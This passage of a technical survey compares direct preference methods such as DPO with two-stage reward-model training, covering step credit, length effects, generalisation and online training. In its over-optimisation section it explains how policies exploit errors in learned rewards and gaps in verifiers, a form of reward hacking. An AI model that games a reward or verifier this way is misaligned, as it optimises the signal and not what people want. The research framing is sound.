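Step labels can be better in mathematics, because a model can write many continuations from any point in a solution with little compute. Step-DPO (2024), as described in *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), treats the correct early steps as part of the prompt and compares a right and a wrong version of the next step. *MDPO* (2025) looks for the step after which a larger share of sampled continuations goes wrong, then builds a pair that branches just before it. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) takes its step labels from Math-Shepherd, a process reward model trained on the outcomes of sampled completions instead of human labels. To keep labels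 reliable, *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) requires a minimum margin between the two steps being compared and draws new pairs from the current policy in each round.

Assigning credit or blame to individual steps is harder for agents, because restarting a web task from step eight, for example, means restoring the website to its state at that step. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes CausalFlow, which intervenes on individual steps to find the one that caused the failure and pairs it with a validated correction.

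### Long runs and short runs

Failed runs are often long because a lost agent keeps going until it reaches the step limit. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld in which a success took 14 turns and a failure on the same task took 50. The failure has 79.5% of the tokens and therefore 79.5% of the weight in a loss that averages over all tokens.

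Their training code also turns each turn into a separate example and averages the reward over examples. The average for these two runs is then 14/64, or 0.22, instead of 0.5. The two distortions offset each other. In the table, the push on a run is its share of the turns (or one half, with equal weights) times the distance of its reward from the average. The last two columns give measured success rates on ALFWorld for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters:

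| Correction | Push up on success | Push down on failure | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.17 | 73.4% | 74.2% |
| Count each outcome once | 0.11 | 0.39 | 38.3% | 61.7% |
| Weight runs equally | 0.39 | 0.11 | 76.6% | 77.3% |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.25 | 82.8% | 81.2% |

Counting each outcome once badly hurt performance when it was the only correction, probably because long failures then dominated the update. Making both corrections only rescales the push for these two runs, but in the experiments' groups of eight it also stops a 40-turn success from counting four times as much as a 10-turn one. The main results come from a single random seed. On WebShop, where successes and failures have more similar lengths, both corrections together raised the smaller model's success rate from 65.6% to 70.3% but lowered the larger one's from 64.8% to 57.0%.

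Length affects pairwise losses too. CPL has no reference policy, so a run's score is a sum of log-probabilities. If each action has probability 0.9 and there is no discount, the score is −1.1 for ten steps and −5.3 for fifty, so a fifty-step success scores lower than a ten-step failure. In DPO every score starts at zero, but a longer run's score changes faster. Lowering each step's log-probability by 0.1 lowers a ten-step score by 1 and a fifty-step score by 5.

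Dividing each score by the run's length removes this advantage, but the opening steps that two runs share no longer cancel if the runs differ in length. If a ten-step success and a fifty-step failure begin with the same steps, each of those steps gets a weight of 1/10 from the success and −1/50 from the failure, so training makes them more likely.

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, derive a form of length normalisation. A KL penalty on the actions in each state gives every state its own constant Z, and these constants don't cancel between runs that visit different states. They penalise the divergence between state-visitation distributions instead, which leaves one Z for all states. A run's total reward then includes β log Z once per step, discounted by γ. With γ = 0.9, these terms add up to 6.5 β log Z over ten steps and 9.9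 β log Z over fifty, so they still don't cancel. Dividing each total by (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), where T is the run's length, makes them equal. The result is the DPO loss with the log-ratio at step t, counting from zero, multiplied by

(γᵗ − γᵀ) / (1 − γᵀ)

They acknowledge that this is an approximation, since no policy may be able to produce the ideal visitation distribution.

These weights favour early steps. In the shirt example with γ = 0.9, the weight falls from 1 at the first step to 0.20 at the eighth. If the paired success has a different opening, the seven correct steps get 92% of the push on the failed run and the mistake gets 4%, which is worse than using no discount. Discounting makes more sense when the late part of a failed run is meaningless. Shi and colleagues found that a small γ worked best when the losing runs contained repeated actions and meaningless words, and that a larger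 γ worked best after they removed such runs.

The normalised loss's gains over DPO were mostly small. With noisy losing runs, it raised Llama-2-7B's WebShop reward from 0.641 to 0.666 but lowered its reward on familiar ALFWorld tasks from 0.474 to 0.433. With clean losing runs, it beat ETO by 0.724 to 0.685 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks and by only 0.701 to 0.698 on WebShop. Its advantage was clearest in a test that varied the length of the noisy losing runs. DPO's performance fell rapidly as those runs got longer, while the normalised loss's did not.

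### Using length as a sign of quality

When agents operate a computer through its screen, long successful runs usually contain wasted clicks. *Beyond Success and Failure* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) therefore modifies REAL, the classification loss that scores each run by its average log-ratio. It adds 0.03 to a successful run's score for each step above the group's weighted average length. With a higher score, the loss raises the run's probability less, as it would for a run the policy had already learned. If two successful runs have equal scores before this addition, one that is ten steps longer gets 26% less weight than the other.

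The method compares the screenshots of each failed run with those of the shortest known successful run and finds where the two diverge. The more steps the failed run takes after that point, the more strongly the loss lowers its probability. A ten-step run that goes wrong immediately gets 23% more weight than a ten-step run that goes wrong at step eight. The weight applies to the whole run, so the loss still lowers the probability of the second run's seven correct steps as strongly as that of its mistake.

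On 222 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, an 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 42.7% of the time before training, 47.2% after training with GRPO, 47.3% with REAL and 50.0% with the new loss. The lead over REAL is about six tasks, and Gu and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best evaluation score. On tasks where all the compared models had the same outcome, successful runs averaged 19.84 steps before training, 9.13 with REAL and 8.19 with the new loss, so REAL alone accounts for most of the shortening.

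### Segments and progress in robot control

Preference labels in robotics usually compare segments of a recording, so an advantage function learned from them only has to get each segment's total right. If a five-step segment has a total of 5, the function could assign 1 to each step, or 5 to one step and 0 to the rest. Most methods still train the policy on the function's values for single steps. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) instead clones the recorded actions with a weight of exp(A/λ), where A is the advantage of the whole segment and λ controls how much more weight the best segments get.

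On ten simulated robot-arm tasks with 500 preferences, this method succeeded 78% of the time. Weighting single steps with the same kind of advantage function succeeded 63% or 67% of the time, depending on the network. CPL reached 67.6% and P-IQL 70.7%, whereas CPL did better than P-IQL in Hejna and colleagues' tests. When Taranovic and colleagues kept the advantage function fixed but shortened the segments used for cloning from 64 steps to 8, success fell from 78.2% to 64.3%.

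Coarser credit did better here partly because the recordings came from four policies of different skill. An entire segment tended to be good or bad, so the weights mostly had to distinguish better policies from worse ones. Segment-level weighting gives every step in a segment the same weight, and Taranovic and colleagues expect single-step weights to work better when a segment mixes good and bad actions, as in the shirt task.

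Another option is to score each segment by how much progress the robot made during it. Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, compare a robot's camera images with those from a few demonstrations to estimate how far it has progressed through the task in the right order. A segment's score is the robot's progress at the end minus its progress at the start. The higher-scoring segment in each pair is labelled as preferred, and training uses CPL with a reference policy. A good opening segment can therefore be preferred even if the run later fails.

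Taking the difference matters because adding up the progress at each step would give a higher score to a robot that stands still near the end of a task than to one that advances quickly near the beginning. On a task where an arm lifts a cube, a policy trained on labels from the sum succeeded 32.0% of the time, compared with 96.7% for one trained on labels from the difference.

Luu and colleagues also fine-tuned GR00T N1.7, a 3-billion-parameter robot model, on ten longer tasks, using five demonstrations and 20 of the model's own runs for each. They compared only segments that began at about the same level of progress, as a partial substitute for a shared opening. Average success rose from 50.5% to 72.1%. Imitating the demonstrations and successful runs reached 64.8%, and it also required knowing which runs had succeeded. Neither method helped on a task with two coffee pots, where none of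 the model's 20 runs succeeded. The progress measure assumes the robot moves fairly steadily towards the goal, so it may penalise a necessary step backwards, such as moving an object out of the way.

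## What these objectives share with reward models, and where they differ

Luu and colleagues turned a robot's progress scores into preference pairs, but they could have used the scores as a reward for reinforcement learning instead. Anyone with labelled trajectories can similarly train a policy on them directly or use the two-stage method, which learns a reward model first.

Reward models and DPO train on the same labels, usually with the same logistic loss on the gap between two trajectories' scores. They differ in how they compute each score. A reward model uses a small extra layer on top of a language model, while DPO uses the implicit reward, which is the scaled log-ratio of the trajectory's probability under the policy to its probability under a reference model. Gaikwad shows that a pairwise loss can modify the gap in only three ways, by adding a term to each trajectory's score, multiplying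 the gap by a weight, or applying a different function to it.

Direct training ends with this loss. The two-stage method then samples new responses from the policy, and its reinforcement-learning step usually weights each response by its own advantage instead of comparing it with a paired response.

### When both methods reach the same policy

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods give the same policy if the reward model can express exactly the same scores as the policy's log-probabilities, the optimisation is exact, and the policy network can represent the best policy for the learned reward. The reward model is then another way of writing down the policy, so fitting either gives the same result, just as fitting a circle's radius to some measurements gives the same circle as fitting its area.

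The theorem holds even if the dataset is small or the model of how people choose is wrong, so the two methods can reach the same wrong policy. To find the policy that is best for the labelers, both methods also need preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model and enough comparisons to link every response to every other.

### Preferences that no score can explain

Suppose three raters rank responses A, B and C as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of them prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Under Bradley–Terry, a two-thirds preference means a score gap of log 2, or 0.69, so the three gaps would have to add up to 2.08. But the gaps are A minus B, B minus C and C minus A, which always add up to zero. The best fit therefore gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every comparison.

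A reward model and DPO both make this mistake, because both give each response a single score. Swamy and colleagues note that pooling different raters' judgements often produces such cycles, and they suggest models that judge two responses together. Deriving a method from game theory doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Four of the nine methods that Gaikwad groups with DPO come from game theory, including SPPO and Nash-MD, but by Gaikwad's analysis their losses still compare one score with another.

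### Responses missing from the data

In the three-response case, suppose the good response beats the bad one 88% of the time and nobody has compared the unlabelled response with either. A reward model might learn scores of 1 and −1 for the first two. Its score for the unlabelled response depends on how the network generalises. If that score is 0, the optimal policy at β = 1 produces the unlabelled response 43% of the time; if it is 3, the policy does so 94% of the time. The DPO loss is the same for both policies, so training directly on that loss could produce either one.

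A separate reward model can therefore make the same error as DPO, but the error is easier to catch. During reinforcement learning, the policy produces the unlabelled response, the reward model scores it, and a developer can read it and add a label. Developers don't get this chance when they train directly on recorded pairs. The KL penalty also differs, because reinforcement learning measures it on the policy's current responses.

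*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) makes this argument formally. In Swamy and colleagues' summary, DPO and IPO can't keep the policy close to the reference unless their data cover more of the possible responses than online methods need. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the advantage of online training but doubt that it is the full explanation. Adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO doesn't completely close the gap, and SimPO, a direct method with no reference policy, does well on several benchmarks.

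### Policies that cannot express the optimum

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows with a small example that DPO can go wrong even with unlimited, error-free comparisons of every response. Three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, respectively. Raising the probability of the first response therefore lowers that of the second, which has the highest reward.

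Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. The first deserves to win most of these, so DPO raises θ until the policy's scores match the observed win rate, and the best response loses probability as a side effect. At β = 1, the example gives these policies:

| Training | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Reward 1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
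| DPO, mostly first against third | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, mostly first against second | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

In the second row, DPO has made the policy worse than it was before training. This is more serious than likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response becomes less likely but still gains probability relative to the rejected one. Here the best response becomes less likely while a worse one becomes more likely. The result also depends on which pairs were collected, even though all of them are labeled correctly.

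The two-stage method does better because its reward model can give the three responses three separate scores, and training then finds the best compromise the policy can represent. If the reward model also had only one adjustable number, the method would have the same error as DPO. It is harder to judge how much this matters for language models. Their policies have far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so some version of the problem must arise, but reward models usually have about as many parameters as the policy.

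Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix, AuxDPO, that still trains the policy directly. It adds a free number to the score of each recorded response, so that the loss can fit rewards the policy can't express. Without a constraint, these numbers could account for all the preferences and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore adds a penalty that discourages them from varying in any direction in which the policy could move. In the example, this forces the numbers for the first two responses to be equal, so θ has to account for the whole difference between those responses. AuxDPO then reaches the policy in the third row whichever pairs are most common in the data. It doesn't do as well as the last row because its derivation assumes a large β, which keeps the policy close to its starting point.

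Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.4% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, before preference training. After training on the chat preferences in UltraFeedback, it scored 27.1% with DPO, 32.6% with DPO-Positive and 39.3% with AuxDPO. With preference pairs made from MMLU-Pro's own questions, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. These comparisons include only direct methods, so they support AuxDPO over DPO but don't show that AuxDPO matches two-stage training on a real model.

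### How implicit rewards generalise

A policy trained with DPO can also rank new responses by their implicit rewards. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared these rankings with those of separate, explicit reward models. They started both from the same six language models, with one to eight billion parameters, and used the same pairs and the same loss. The table gives the share of new pairs that each kind of reward ranked correctly:

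| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics, same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics, another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Razin and colleagues trace the difference to wording. An explicit reward is the inner product of a learned vector and the hidden vector h that summarises the prompt and the complete response. If training adjusts only the learned vector, one step on a pair changes a new response's reward in proportion to

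h_new · (h⁺ − h⁻)

A new response's reward rises if its hidden vector is more similar to the preferred response's than to the rejected response's. Hidden vectors largely encode meaning, so the reward can rise even if the new response shares no words with the training data.

An implicit reward also depends on the exact tokens. For one-token responses, DPO's gradient acts only on the logits of the two tokens in the pair. If the hidden vectors stay fixed, the relative reward of two tokens that never appear in training does not change, and Razin and colleagues prove that accuracy on such tokens stays at 50%. Accuracy can be even lower for longer responses. Raising the probability of one wording can take probability from others that fit the same context, so a paraphrase of a good answer may lose reward.

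They demonstrated this with prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. In training, the preferred responses were four handwritten expressions of agreement, and the rejected ones were four of disagreement. Both kinds of reward ranked these responses perfectly, even on new prompts. On paraphrases, the explicit rewards were still always right, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. This test is extreme because it uses only four phrases on each side. With the varied responses in UltraFeedback, the gap was only six points after paraphrasing and translation.

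Defenders of direct methods can point to the third row of the table, where implicit rewards trained on chat scored ten points higher on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not establish why. They also reject the popular argument that implicit rewards have a harder task because the policy must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them.

Their counterexample uses Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. These are easy to check but hard to find. A one-billion-parameter model trained with the DPO loss told correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model, yet it never produced a correct route. This can happen because, as with TraC's scores, a response can have a high implicit reward and still be very unlikely. To create a reward gap of 1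 between right and wrong answers at β = 1, training needs to make the right answers at most 2.7 times as likely. If their probability started at one in a billion, it can stay below one in 300 million.

The same result also shows a risk of direct training, since the policy failed at the task even though its implicit reward was nearly perfect. A developer would still need some way to search for responses with a high implicit reward.

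### Why online training does better

Published comparisons mostly find that training on fresh samples scored by a reward model beats offline training on fixed pairs. Swamy and colleagues point out that this is odd, because the reward model learns from the same human labels as DPO does, and sampling from the policy adds no new information about what people want.

The experiments compared offline and online training of Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts. Both versions used the DPO loss, so only the data differed. The offline version trained on human comparisons. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of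 the data. Online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels.

They then tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly changed the win rate, which suggests that fresh samples don't help simply by making optimisation easier. The gain from reward models persisted when every training pair came from a single policy, which suggests that it doesn't depend on learning from more varied data. Explicit reward models generalised better than implicit ones and were better at picking the best of many new summaries. But they were already more accurate on held-out human comparisons from the original dataset, so better generalisation to unfamiliar text can't be the root cause.

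Their preferred explanation is that rewards are often simpler than policies. In a maze, it takes little data to learn that a good path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy has to specify which way to turn at every junction. DPO has to learn the policy directly, which is harder because its token scores must reflect everything that could follow each token. On this account, reinforcement learning helps because the two-stage method first finds a simple reward that fits the data, then narrows the search to policies that are optimal for that reward.

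If this explanation is right, the gap should close when the reward is no simpler than the policy. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they limited summaries to two words, which makes the policy simpler, and online training added only about one percentage point. Second, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that measures how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a human-written one. Grading by ROUGE-L requires a copy of every human summary, and a program with those copies could also write the best answers. Online training gave no improvement in this test, although another round of offline DPO still helped slightly.

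Both predictions held, but other explanations would also fit. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, and a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them, so the coverage argument also predicts a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model could only estimate the score without access to the human summary, and an inaccurate reward model wouldn't help under most theories.

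The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment is compatible with this explanation because the two concern different outcomes. Razin and colleagues measured how accurately a reward ranks responses, whereas Swamy and colleagues want to explain how good the resulting policy is. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of producing answers may explain why policies trained with DPO do worse, but the two groups disagree about why explicit rewards are more accurate. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to simplicity, and Razin and colleagues to a weaker dependence on wording.

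The weakness lies in training on a fixed set of pairs, not in contrastive losses themselves, because the online runs used the DPO loss too. Part of the published gap may also come from poorly tuned baselines, since Swamy and colleagues' offline DPO scored well above earlier reports after long tuning. Im and colleagues write that developers still use direct methods successfully, and cite Llama 3 and OLMo.

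### Rewards learned from successes and failures

Researchers in robotics and control were learning explicit rewards from good and bad trajectories before DPO existed. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations and then finds a policy that earns it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) extended this to failed demonstrations. It looks for a reward whose best policy resembles the successful demonstrations and differs from the failed ones, as measured by how often each shows certain features, such as being close to an obstacle. In their experiments with simulated and real robots, adding the failures helped most when there were few successes. (For rewards based on a density ratio between good and bad data, see "Matching the states that good demonstrators reach and avoiding those of bad ones".)

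T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, needs only demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It trains a network with the Bradley–Terry loss to predict a higher total reward for a better demonstration than for a worse one, then runs reinforcement learning on the predicted reward. If the better demonstrations of a running robot travel further, the network may learn to reward distance, and the policy can then run further than any demonstrator. On Atari games and simulated robots, the learned policies often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration. Training a policy directly on the same recordings lacks this mechanism for outperforming the demonstrators, because it only changes the probabilities of recorded actions. The risk with T-REX is that the predicted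 reward is least reliable where the policy outperforms its demonstrators.

Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, applies a similar loss to hospital records. The aim is to learn when to treat patients who may develop septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A successful trajectory is the record of a patient who avoided shock, and a failed one is that of a patient who went into it. The method, CCHAL, minimises

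−Σ wᵢ wⱼ log σ( J(τᵢ⁺) − J(τⱼ⁻) ), summed over every pair of a success and a failure

where J is a trajectory's total reward, with each decision weighted, and wᵢ and wⱼ are weights for the two trajectories.

The decision weights combine an estimate of how much the decision contributed to the outcome with a measure of whether it was typical of successes or failures. To measure typicality, CCHAL finds the 15 most similar moments in the records of patients with successful outcomes and the 15 most similar in the records of patients with failed outcomes, and compares what the clinicians did. It compares only patients with the same initial risk, because a high-risk patient's recovery is little help in judging the care of someone who was never in danger.

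The policy itself imitates only the successful trajectories. The reward's role is to help divide the trajectories into stages, each with its own pattern of treatment. Islam tested the method on records from the Mayo Clinic, the Christiana Care hospitals and MIMIC-III, a public intensive-care database, and also on students using a tutoring program. The table gives the Jaccard index, which measures the overlap between the actions a policy predicts and the recorded ones. THEMES is an earlier method without the contrast:

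| Data | THEMES | CCHAL without failures in the reward | CCHAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic | 0.744 | 0.540 | 0.794 |
| Christiana Care | 0.517 | 0.468 | 0.605 |
| MIMIC-III | 0.883 | 0.776 | 0.890 |
| Tutoring program | 0.617 | 0.623 | 0.633 |

The failures appear to help a great deal in the first two datasets. However, removing either part of the decision weights lowered the Mayo Clinic score nearly as much as removing the failures did, to 0.545 or 0.558. Three such different components are unlikely to contribute about equally, so the full method may differ from its reduced versions in some other way. The published algorithm also keeps the policy with the best test-set score, which tends to inflate results.

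A bigger limitation is that the scores measure agreement with clinicians, not benefit to patients. In one case study, CCHAL recommended treatment 65 minutes after the patient arrived, about seven hours before the clinicians began it. Islam presents this as a possible advantage, but nobody knows whether earlier treatment would have helped this patient, and the dissertation cites evidence linking unnecessary antibiotics to higher mortality. The labels are also an imperfect measure of care, since some patients go into shock despite good care because they were sicker to begin with. CCHAL separates patients by initial risk when it weights decisions, but its loss compares every success with every failure, so the reward may partly reflect how ill the patients were.

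### Over-optimisation

Direct and two-stage training both learn the labellers' mistakes, and optimisation can amplify them. Suppose labellers choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the longer answer then has a reward advantage of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e^(log(1.5)/0.1) = 1.5^10, which is about 58. If the two answers started out equally likely, the optimal policy gives the longer one about 98% of the time. DPO and the two-stage method have the same optimum here, so this applies to both.

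Errors in the learned reward have a similar effect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they optimised a policy against one of the smaller models, that model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell. With reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed the curve

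d · (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, and a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), after which further optimisation makes the policy worse.

Direct methods showed the same pattern, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with DPO, IPO and SLiC at a range of KL divergences. Quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference, and the decline often began during the first pass through the data. More recently, Pipano and colleagues measured the same kind of decline in DPO's summaries over four epochs.

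With a separate reward model, a developer can collect labels on the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Direct training on fixed pairs does not allow this correction, so developers usually protect against errors by stopping early, raising β or changing the loss. Verifiers remove the need for a learned reward, but they can also have gaps that a policy can exploit (see "Training on the policy's own successes and failures").

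Im and colleagues take the last approach. They argue that their explanation of over-optimisation, the missing constant, applies to methods both with and without a reference policy, while earlier explanations covered only one or the other. They therefore added their penalty on changes in the pair's combined probability to both DPO and SimPO. With SimPO, the preferred responses stayed about as likely as before and the rejected ones became much less likely. Across several preference datasets, the implicit rewards were at least as accurate with the penalty as without it.
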